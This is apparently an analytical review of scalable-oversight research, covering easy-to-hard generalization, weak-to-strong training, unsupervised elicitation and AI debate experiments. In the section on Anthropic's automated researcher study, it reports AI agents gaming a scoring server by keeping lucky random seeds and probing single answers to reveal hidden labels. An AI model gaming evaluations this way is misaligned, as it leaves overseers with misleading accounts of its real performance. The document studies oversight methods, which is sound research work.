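Hase and colleagues used four datasets of science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They defined difficulty in several ways, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps, and tested both training models on examples and putting worked examples in their prompts. Easy examples usually gave between 70% and 100% of the improvement on hard questions that hard examples gave. The researchers attributed this to the model already having the skills for hard questions, so that easy examples were enough to bring them out. They also found that easy data could be the better choice when hard questions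 cost more to label or were mislabelled more often. They warned that the share might begin to fall once the difference in difficulty became large enough.

Training on easy questions can recover a high share of the gap without improving the model much. If training on hard questions adds two points, training on easy ones can recover the whole gap by also adding two. Hase and colleagues also needed correct answers to score the hard questions. A school pupil would struggle to label a college physics question, but somebody knew the answer. Using the result for oversight means assuming that it extends to questions nobody can answer.

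Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker generalization. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They sorted the questions into ten levels, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less as the gap widened, and it sometimes made models worse.

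The two studies disagree partly because they measure difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that how hard people consider a question is only weakly related to how hard it is for models. Hase and colleagues used human difficulty, which is more relevant to oversight because it determines which questions people can label. But if questions that are hard for people are only slightly harder for models, their test may have involved only a small increase in difficulty for the models. The increase might be larger for questions that nobody can answer.

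The training method matters as well. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) notes that models trained only to imitate solutions to easy problems often fail on hard ones. Models trained to evaluate solutions to easy problems could still evaluate solutions to harder ones well enough to guide the training of a model that solves them. With human supervision on only the three easiest levels of a mathematics dataset, this approach beat two standard methods that used all five. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small problems about networks of connected points helped with large ones under every method except plain imitation.

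### What benchmark questions leave out

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test questions make these methods look better than they are. Benchmarks seldom contain a misleading cue that is more noticeable to the model than the truth. They also tend to include similar numbers of true and false examples, and every question has an answer. The researchers built datasets without these advantages.

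They tested easy-to-hard generalization alongside unsupervised elicitation, which tries to bring out what a model knows without using correct labels. Many of the methods use a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. An unsupervised method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) searches for a pattern that gives a claim and its denial confident, opposite scores. Another, based on principal component analysis (PCA), searches for the pattern of activity in which such pairs differ most. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, and later prompts include those labelled examples.

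| Difficulty | Result by method |
|---|---|
| A professor endorses one of two mathematical solutions at random | Most methods lose more than 10 points of accuracy. |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Most methods stay within 5 points of their usual accuracy. |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stay within 2 points. |
| Political statements, where the question is whether they are true | All methods follow political leaning more closely than truth, except combinations of PCA probes. |
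| Online comments, where the question is whether they are sexually explicit | All methods follow toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness, except bootstrapped prompting. |
| Training examples include only correct solutions | CCS and PCA probes do significantly worse than with a balanced set. |
| Training examples include only incorrect solutions | CCS and PCA probes do as well as with a balanced set, or better. |
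| At least 99% of example computer commands are safe | The easy-to-hard probe scores 0.87 with a larger model and 0.67 with a smaller one. No other method exceeds 0.75. |
| Political opinions mixed with mathematics | All methods are about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. |

Each score for computer commands is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

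The professor's endorsement resembles a problem that real overseers would face. If a model represents what people believe more prominently than what is true, a method meant to find the truth may find the popular belief instead. The correct answers reveal this mistake on a benchmark, but nothing would reveal it on a question where experts share a false belief.

For the last test, Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematical claims. An ideal method would give definite scores to mathematical claims and middling ones to opinions, which would put this share close to 100%, while a method that treated both alike would get 50%. Every method stayed below 60%, although some were good at telling correct mathematics from incorrect. Questions without answers also complicate the invented developer's calculation, in which u stood for the success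 rate on tasks that nobody can check. The only successful response to such a question is to express doubt, which a score for right answers does not measure.

These results make it hard to defend the assumption that answers are missing at random, because the features that make a question easy to score may also make it easy for the method. If that were true for every method and question, failure on benchmarks would carry over to real tasks, but success would not. However, CCS and PCA probes did no worse when all the training examples were incorrect, so one of these features sometimes makes no difference to the method. Researchers would have to argue for the direction of the bias in each case.

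The recovery of 70% to 100% in easy-to-hard generalization still holds for the datasets that Hase and colleagues used, but it no longer supports the wider claim that easy labels are enough for tasks people can't check, because those tasks may contain misleading cues. However, Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, one of the methods behind the earlier result. They also went from comparing numbers to solving word problems or spotting malicious code, and these tasks differ much more than school science and college science do. The easy-to-hard probe was also the best method on the computer commands with the larger model, because it never used the unbalanced examples.

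Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies: combining several unsupervised probes, and mixing unsupervised methods with labels from easy questions. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The researchers are most concerned about failures that nobody would notice. If a developer used such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people can't see, the developer would have no correct labels to show that the method had stopped working. They recommend testing on datasets that include these difficulties, but warn that real tasks may contain others that no one has thought to include.

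## Do results from weak models teaching strong ones carry over to humans teaching stronger AI?

Training on easy questions avoids the hard ones that people label badly. Weak-to-strong training uses those bad labels and relies on the stronger model to perform well despite their mistakes. Nobody can yet test this with people teaching a superhuman model, so in 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human teachers.

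### The performance gap recovered

The usual score compares the student with its small teacher and with the ceiling, the same strong model trained on correct labels. This performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A PGR of 1 means that flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitated its teacher perfectly, including its errors, would have a PGR of 0.

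The ceiling is supposed to represent the strong model's full ability on the task. If better training could bring the model to 90%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, and the PGR is 0.5. If the true ceiling could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, the PGR could be anywhere from 0.375 to 0.75. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on the share of the model's ability that the weak labels brought out, and it is exact only if training on correct labels brings out all of that ability.

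A student can also have a high PGR but poor accuracy. A student with a PGR of 0.5 is right 94% of the time if its teacher scores 90% and the ceiling is 98%, but only 75% of the time if the teacher scores 55% and the ceiling is 95%. A developer overseeing a superhuman model would not know the teacher's score or the ceiling, so they could not convert a PGR from an experiment into an error rate.

A positive PGR also doesn't show that the teaching helped, because the formula leaves out how well the student would have done untaught. In the example, a strong model that already scored 78% before fine-tuning would have lost three points by learning from the teacher, and its PGR would still be 0.75. Something similar happened with chess puzzles, where some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

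### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, with the largest pretrained on about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task: 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles that ask for the best move, and the comparisons between chatbot answers that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

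| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls | Teaching in several steps, through models of intermediate size |
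| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little or no gain | Extra training on the chatbot answers without the human preferences |

The confidence loss gave the largest improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for every departure from the teacher's label. The confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the teacher disagrees. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 40% chance of being true and the student leans towards true. With the weights used for the largest students, the training target becomes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.85, which pushes the student further towards true. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

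The method has an advantage on these datasets because it sets the student's threshold so that half the examples in each batch count as true, and the researchers had balanced the datasets to make that roughly correct. They report poor results from confidence losses when one answer was much more common than the other, as it would be for an overseer looking for rare sabotage. With smaller students, the method also did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

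Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to what developers do when they align a model, and it had the lowest PGR. Extra training on the chatbot answers raised it by roughly 10 to 20 points. Stopping training when the student scored best against the correct answers brought the PGR to 30–40%, but an overseer without correct answers could not know when to stop. Students of much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse before they had seen all the data once, because they had begun to learn the teacher's mistakes.

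### Is training on correct labels an upper limit?

The ordinary ceiling can be too low. In the reward-modelling experiment, the extra training on chatbot answers also improved the models that learned from correct labels, so Burns and colleagues had to compare their students with a higher ceiling.

A teacher may also know things that its student does not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports averages for 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The strong models scored 75.1% before training. Compared with that starting score, weak teachers fine-tuned for the task scored 4.1 points higher, their students 7.4 points higher, and strong models trained on correct labels 11.2 points higher. Treating this last score as the ceiling gives a PGR of 3.3 ÷ 7.1, or 46%. But the students also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that their teachers got right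 and the ceiling models got wrong. If the ceiling allows for the teachers' extra knowledge, it rises to 14.1 points above the starting score and the PGR falls to 33%.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports students that reached the usual ceiling and sometimes passed it. The method uses a teacher's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, and trains the student only on those labels. A PGR above 1 means that the ceiling was not a true maximum, at least in those cases.

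Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with the teacher. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent. It scores each candidate set as

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two terms. Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others. Suppose that the model has to judge whether honesty is more harmless than lying, and whether writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. Calling both claims true fits a single idea of harmlessness, so each label makes the other easier to predict. The second term stops the algorithm from also accepting the reverse of either claim. Without it, giving every example the same label could score well.

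The search starts from eight or so random labels, then adds others one at a time and revises earlier ones. A model fine-tuned on the resulting labels scored 77.0% at recognising correct mathematical solutions, against 78.1% for one fine-tuned on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the scores were 90.9% and 92.0%. A model can therefore come within about a point of the ceiling set by correct labels without any teacher, so a PGR near 1 on such tasks may owe little to the teacher.

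### When the labels come from people

Researchers often have to treat human labels as correct, and these labels are easier to beat. On Alpaca, a dataset of chatbot answers, ICM led to 68.0% accuracy and human labels to 65.5%. Part of the difference probably comes from noise in individual annotators' labels, because each training example had one person's label while the test used the majority view of four people.

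Better human labels could reverse ICM's advantage. Wen, Ankner and colleagues trained reward models based on Claude Sonnet 4 on 5,000 comparisons, and those trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels were more accurate on average than those trained with ICM. The gap was clearest on difficult chats and mathematics, where the human-labelled model reached 66% accuracy and most of the others were close to chance. Even so, assistants trained with the two kinds of reward model did equally well on average when scored by a third reward model. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

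In one small experiment, people taught a model that was better than they were at telling which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators were right 60% of the time on the test questions and 53.8% of the time on the 48 examples they labelled for training. The model reached about 80% with correct labels and with ICM, but the human labels did not bring out its full ability. This agrees with the pessimistic reading of the 2023 results, though labels barely better than chance are a severe test, and the researchers put them in the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them.

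ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it represents the task. To show this, the researchers invented a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involves the sun. Canavan and colleagues also found that such methods may pick out whatever is most salient, even when it isn't the truth. Someone still has to specify the concept they want and check that the model has found it.

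Other work has tested whether conclusions about training methods still hold when humans replace models as the teachers. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) compares two ways of using unreliable feedback. One adjusts the model directly to match people's preferences, while the other uses the preferences to replace bad examples in the training data and then retrains the model from scratch. The second did better both when small language models simulated the weak supervisor and when people worked under a time limit. This agreement is useful to a developer who has to choose between the methods. But people short of time differ from people who could not understand the answer however long they looked, so the ranking may not hold for the latter.

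### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues name two ways their set-up differs from the real problem. The first, imitation saliency, concerns how easily the student can predict its teacher's mistakes. Language models have had far more practice predicting people than predicting small language models, so the easiest thing for a superhuman model to learn from human labels might be to answer as a person would, errors included.

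In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. That is encouraging only if human errors are equally hard to copy. To test what happens when errors are easy to copy, the researchers added a sentence to every question, presenting the teacher's answer as somebody's opinion and asking the student what it thought. The student could then imitate the teacher just by repeating that answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

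This is an extreme case, since no real dataset includes the overseer's verdict beside each question. Another experiment varied the kind of error while keeping the teacher's accuracy the same. When the teacher was a simple classifier that used some of the same internal features as the student, the student could reproduce the teacher's errors and was barely more accurate than the teacher. When the errors were random, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels, because the only pattern it could learn from them was the correct one.

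Human labels contain both random and systematic errors. When a tired reviewer clicks the wrong button, the model can't predict the mistake and will average it out. But it can learn a pattern such as a shared misconception or a preference for confident prose. Replacing small models with people would therefore lower the PGR if most human errors are systematic, and could raise it if most are random. The concern is greatest for questions beyond human ability, where reviewers are likely to rely on the same surface features.

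The mistakes that teacher and student share also matter. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that students gained less when their errors resembled the teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy, and adjusting for them reduces it to −0.35. A model trained on human writing may also have picked up human misconceptions, which human labels would then reinforce.

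Training on more data makes a student more likely to copy its teacher's mistakes. With unlimited examples, a student that simply fits its teacher's labels should copy them exactly, for a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of language models in which the student's advantage eventually collapsed as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew, even when the student was far more capable. The result of an experiment therefore depends partly on how many labels the researchers use. A developer who collects more human labels to make a model safer could pass the point at which extra labels help.

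### Pretraining leakage

The second difference is that today's strong models have already been trained on examples of people doing the tasks. Pretraining data includes forums where people ask and answer simple science questions much like those in the test sets. A weak teacher then only has to bring out what the student learned in pretraining. Nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to train on, so its superhuman abilities may come from other kinds of training and be harder to bring out.

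Burns and colleagues ran one test without this leakage, using images. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Larger DINO model | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

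Students can evidently outdo a weak teacher without having seen the answers. But the images show ordinary things that people recognise easily, so the test doesn't cover abilities beyond human ones. We also can't use it to work out how much of the PGR on language tasks came from leakage, because the language experiments had no version without leakage.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how much pretraining a student needs in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They took 471 saved versions of two language models, from the earliest stages of pretraining to the last, and trained each on a weaker model's judgements of which chatbot answers were more helpful or harmless. The earliest versions did not outperform their teacher. Later ones did, and after that the gains levelled off. The students did best when, before this training, a simple classifier could detect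 the relevant concept from the model's internal activity.

This makes pretraining necessary for success with language models, at least on these tasks, but doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible. A model might need to have read people's judgements of helpfulness, which would be leakage, or it might only need a general understanding of language that lets it work them out. A superhuman model would not have read such judgements about its superhuman abilities, but it might have the general understanding.

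### Which way the differences push

If Burns and colleagues are right that both differences inflate their results, a PGR from their experiments is an upper bound on what the same method would achieve with human teachers. Plain fine-tuning on human labels would then achieve at most 10% on reward modelling, and could fall far below 80% on language tasks.

Both effects plausibly run in the expected direction, and the evidence is stronger for imitation, where an experiment changed the PGR as predicted. But either could go the other way. Random human errors could make imitation less of a problem than it was with small models, and a far more capable student might represent a concept such as honesty more clearly than any model in the study. Nobody has measured the size of either effect with human teachers and a model that surpasses them.

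A third difference has the opposite effect. The small teachers labelled every example alone, whereas human overseers could question the model, read a debate between two copies of it or consult other tools before deciding. In terms of the max-min result, the experiment restricts the overseer, so its failures do not carry over to an overseer with those options. The upper bound applies at most to claims about people who label examples unaided and a model that simply learns from the labels. Burns and colleagues' warning about plain RLHF is roughly such a claim.

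They also assume that a pretrained model has no aims that would lead it to deceive its teachers. A model that knew the right answer and chose to withhold it would pose a different problem from one that had learned wrong answers from them.

### From small models to a production model

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Anthropic released in April 2026, tests transfer more directly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and student were small open Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the task was to choose the better of two chatbot answers. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a PGR each time.

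Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The 0.97 is probably higher than the method would score on fresh data of the same kind. The agents saw a score after every submission, so they could select whatever happened to suit the test questions, and the researchers concede that the test set had in effect become a validation set. Some agents went further. One trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Others changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

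The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code, where the task was to recognise correct solutions. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results.

| Method | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The best method did at least twice as well on code as the human-tuned methods, so it can't have worked only on the chat data. The second method relied heavily on the student's answers before any training, and the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

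The last test moved to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and its data on which answers people find helpful. The best configuration improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. That figure is a change in the evaluation score, so it can't be compared directly with the PGR of 0.97.

Accounts differ on which method this test used. Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The technical report says it was a method called EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. If the technical report is right, the method that scored 0.97 has never been tested in production, and the drop was from 0.78.

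EM posterior estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong. It first measures how strongly and how consistently the untrained student prefers one answer over the other across several differently worded prompts. It then estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example, and combines the label with the student's preference to get a probability that each answer is better. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method repeats the estimate with the improved student. The method depends on the student's initial preferences containing some information, because preferences that are close to even give no grounds for overruling the teacher.

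Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that this happened on the production data, where Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect a failure of elicitation, meaning that their question did not draw out all of the model's relevant knowledge. They had asked only for a single letter, A or B, and suggest letting the model reason before it answers, or comparing the probability it assigns to each full response.

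The rival explanation is that the agents had fitted their methods to one dataset and one pair of models. The report supports this too, since it says the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the setting where they found them. Some of their tricks for mathematics and code passed tests on harder questions from the same field, so the usual check for overfitting would have missed them. The second method's failure on code also fits, because it too stopped working once the student's untrained answers became unreliable.

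The two explanations overlap, because a method that needs strong first preferences will work wherever a model has them, and the agents had no reason to look for one that could do without them. But the explanations predict different results. If the problem was elicitation, a better way of asking Sonnet 4 should restore most of the gain, whereas better preferences would help little if the method was fitted to the small models. The researchers have not reported that experiment or a production trial of the 0.97 method, and one null result with one method can't decide between the explanations. Methods that AI agents discover don't inevitably fail at larger scale, since *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports remedies for other problems that worked again on a much larger model.

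## Can an AI judge or a hidden text stand in for a human who knows too little?

Weak-to-strong experiments replace the human teacher with a small model. Debate experiments also need a judge who can't settle the question alone. Researchers create one by hiding a text from someone who could otherwise have read it, or by using an AI model weaker than the debaters. Some studies do both.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

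The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and co-authors had people hold one-turn and two-turn debates on questions from QuALITY, the set of long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

A year later, Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates and skilled debaters. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story and reveal short passages from it. The judge decided when to stop, with a small point penalty for each extra round. Judges chose the correct answer from two options in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They had started close to even odds, so both protocols helped. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

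The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. One reason is that GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it was the consultant, judges were right more often if it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. Debate protects a judge against deception, so it adds little when the consultant is bad at deceiving.

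In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the AI debaters more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to win over the judge. The judges, this time both people and AI models, again couldn't see the story, and software again verified quotations.

| Help given to the judge | People | AI judges |
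|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Debate improved because selecting arguments helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. In debates, human judges made most of their mistakes when the honest debater argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

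### What a quotation can't supply

A judge who has not read a story lacks information but not skill. If the question is why a character left home, a debater can quote her saying that her brother was ill. Once the software confirms the quotation, the judge understands it as well as the debater does. Now suppose the judge must decide whether a proof is valid but can't follow the mathematics. The judge already has the whole proof, so a verified quotation of line 12 doesn't help them tell whether it follows from line 11.

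Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way of finding out.

Hiding a text therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on how well overseers would do with a gap in skill. It stops the judge from reading the material, which those overseers might be able to do. But the judge also gets verified quotations, which overseers of superhuman work may lack. Neither set of options contains the other, so the max-min result doesn't apply.

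The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues included both gaps. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated 128 questions from each of nine tasks before four different AI judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, including mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same material as the debaters and was at a disadvantage only if it was a weaker model. The ninth task used images. The table compares judging a debate with the judge answering the question alone.

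| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Same material for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate | Better with debate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better with debate | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Better with debate | Worse with debate |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most relevant judges, since Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. For these two, debate reliably made up for a missing article but helped little or not at all when the judge was just less capable than the debaters. All the judges still did better when they could read the article than when they judged a debate about it without access to it.

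Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Because consultancy is a weak baseline, Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On tasks without a hidden article, it chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges in consultancy tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. In debate they caught many more of its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones, so their overall accuracy was no higher.

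### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a possible explanation for these mixed results. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or visual logic problem. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it rejected. Debate was compared with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

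| Debater | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in score from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points, not significant |
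| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but not in the two where the critic had no such advantage. It was not enough for the debater to solve more problems than the judge. The gpt-oss models were about nine points apart in problem-solving, much like the two larger Qwen models, but debate helped only the Qwen judge.

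The judges in those two pairings also became less careful when there was a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In the remaining cases with a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. The same two pairings lacked both a better critic and a careful judge, so we can't tell from the data which matters more. The researchers treat the explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

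Where debate helped, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. A superhuman critic would easily be better than a human judge at spotting wrong answers, so the open question is whether the human could check its claims. This is easier in programming, where a critic can name an input that makes the program fail. The judge can confirm the failure without the skill needed to find it, much as with a verified quotation.

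### Human judges and little-known technologies

Studies that used AI models as judges to test a gap in ability don't show how well people would have done. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared AI judges with human ones. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on 100 details of ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in each pair over three rounds, without any hidden text.

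The study had 507 human participants in five conditions, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from the 92 who read a debate alone and answered the same question before and after it. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 corrected themselves, while 4 of the 38 who were right changed to the wrong answer. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

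If the debate had only confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to 50%. But guessing would have lowered accuracy among people who began with correct general beliefs about the technology, and their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Confusion is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the rise in this smaller group was not statistically significant. The comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks, because the consultancy group started ten points higher. The two groups finished nine points apart, which is within sampling error for groups of this size.

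Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology, and 58.4% were right. This was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests, about 0.14 without the correction). Their evidence for transfer is that this group was about as accurate as the people asked about the debated question itself. But the true difference between the groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the data are compatible with no transfer.

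### AI judges that already know the answer

The same study gave some AI judges no instructions about what to believe and gave others instructions that included a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The table compares the judges given a false belief with the 45 people who already held one.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy with a false belief | Wrong answers corrected |
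|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% → 58% | 19 of 54 | 20% → 44% | 13 of 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 13 of 30 | 17% → 6% | 6 of 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 5 of 28 | 13% → 8% | 13 of 172 |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 8 of 27 | 18% → 27% | 42 of 163 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 6 of 14 | 6% → 8% | 12 of 186 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 10 of 16 | 4% → 20% | 40 of 191 |

Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's improvement was the only significant change among these models (p = 0.044, against 0.068 for Claude Sonnet 4's decline).

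Starting accuracy explains much of the contrast between people and AI judges. Debate corrected 35% of people's wrong answers and 43% of GPT-5.2's. It also turned about 10% of right answers into wrong ones, both for people and for Claude Sonnet 4. A judge that starts out mostly right has more right answers for debate to overturn and fewer wrong ones to correct. If people had started at 85% and debate had changed their answers at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81%. The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, suggests a sharper difference than the data support.

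The false beliefs were meant to give the AI judges more to correct. People with false beliefs corrected 36% of their wrong answers, GPT-4o corrected 26%, and GPT-5.2 corrected only 4%. The models' lower rates may simply reflect role-play, because the instructions told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective, as well as to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that has the facts and has been told to believe otherwise is also in a different position from a person who has never heard of a technology.

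Assigned beliefs also changed which protocol looked better. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 11% to 21% in consultancy but fell from 13% to 8% in debate. A researcher relying on this judge would have preferred consultancy, but people with false beliefs gained only from debate.

The order of the arguments also affected small open models. Without an assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% after debates. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order, so a result from one AI judge may not hold even for another AI judge.

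### Equal scores, different mistakes

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that an AI judge seemed to be almost exactly as accurate as people. They recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical. GPT-4o debated factual claims about the disease, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it slightly lower, at 60.0%. When GPT-4o judged such debates itself, it was right 69.8% of the time.

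But GPT-4o and the human judges reached the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. If the two accuracies apply to the same cases, it is possible to work out how often each was right:

| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 54% | 16% |
| **Person wrong** | 16% | 14% |

Two judges with these accuracies would have agreed 58% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, and the observed agreement was only ten points higher. GPT-4o was right in about half the cases that people got wrong. The researchers ran the protocol again for the AI judge, so it may have read different arguments, which may explain some of the disagreement.

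Rahman and colleagues also tried to make the AI judge more like the participants by giving it their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. In debates where the debaters knew these details too, its accuracy rose to 78.5%, further from the human figure. The persona did not bring the judge's verdicts closer to people's either, with agreement in debates at 66.1%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a slightly later study that used only an AI judge, warns that such judges probably replicate human judgement imperfectly, especially on subjective questions.

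### Neither a lower bound nor an upper bound

Three of these studies used both human and AI judges. In the next table, the AI judge is Qwen2.5-7B for COVID-19 claims and Claude Sonnet 4, with no assigned belief, for little-known technologies.

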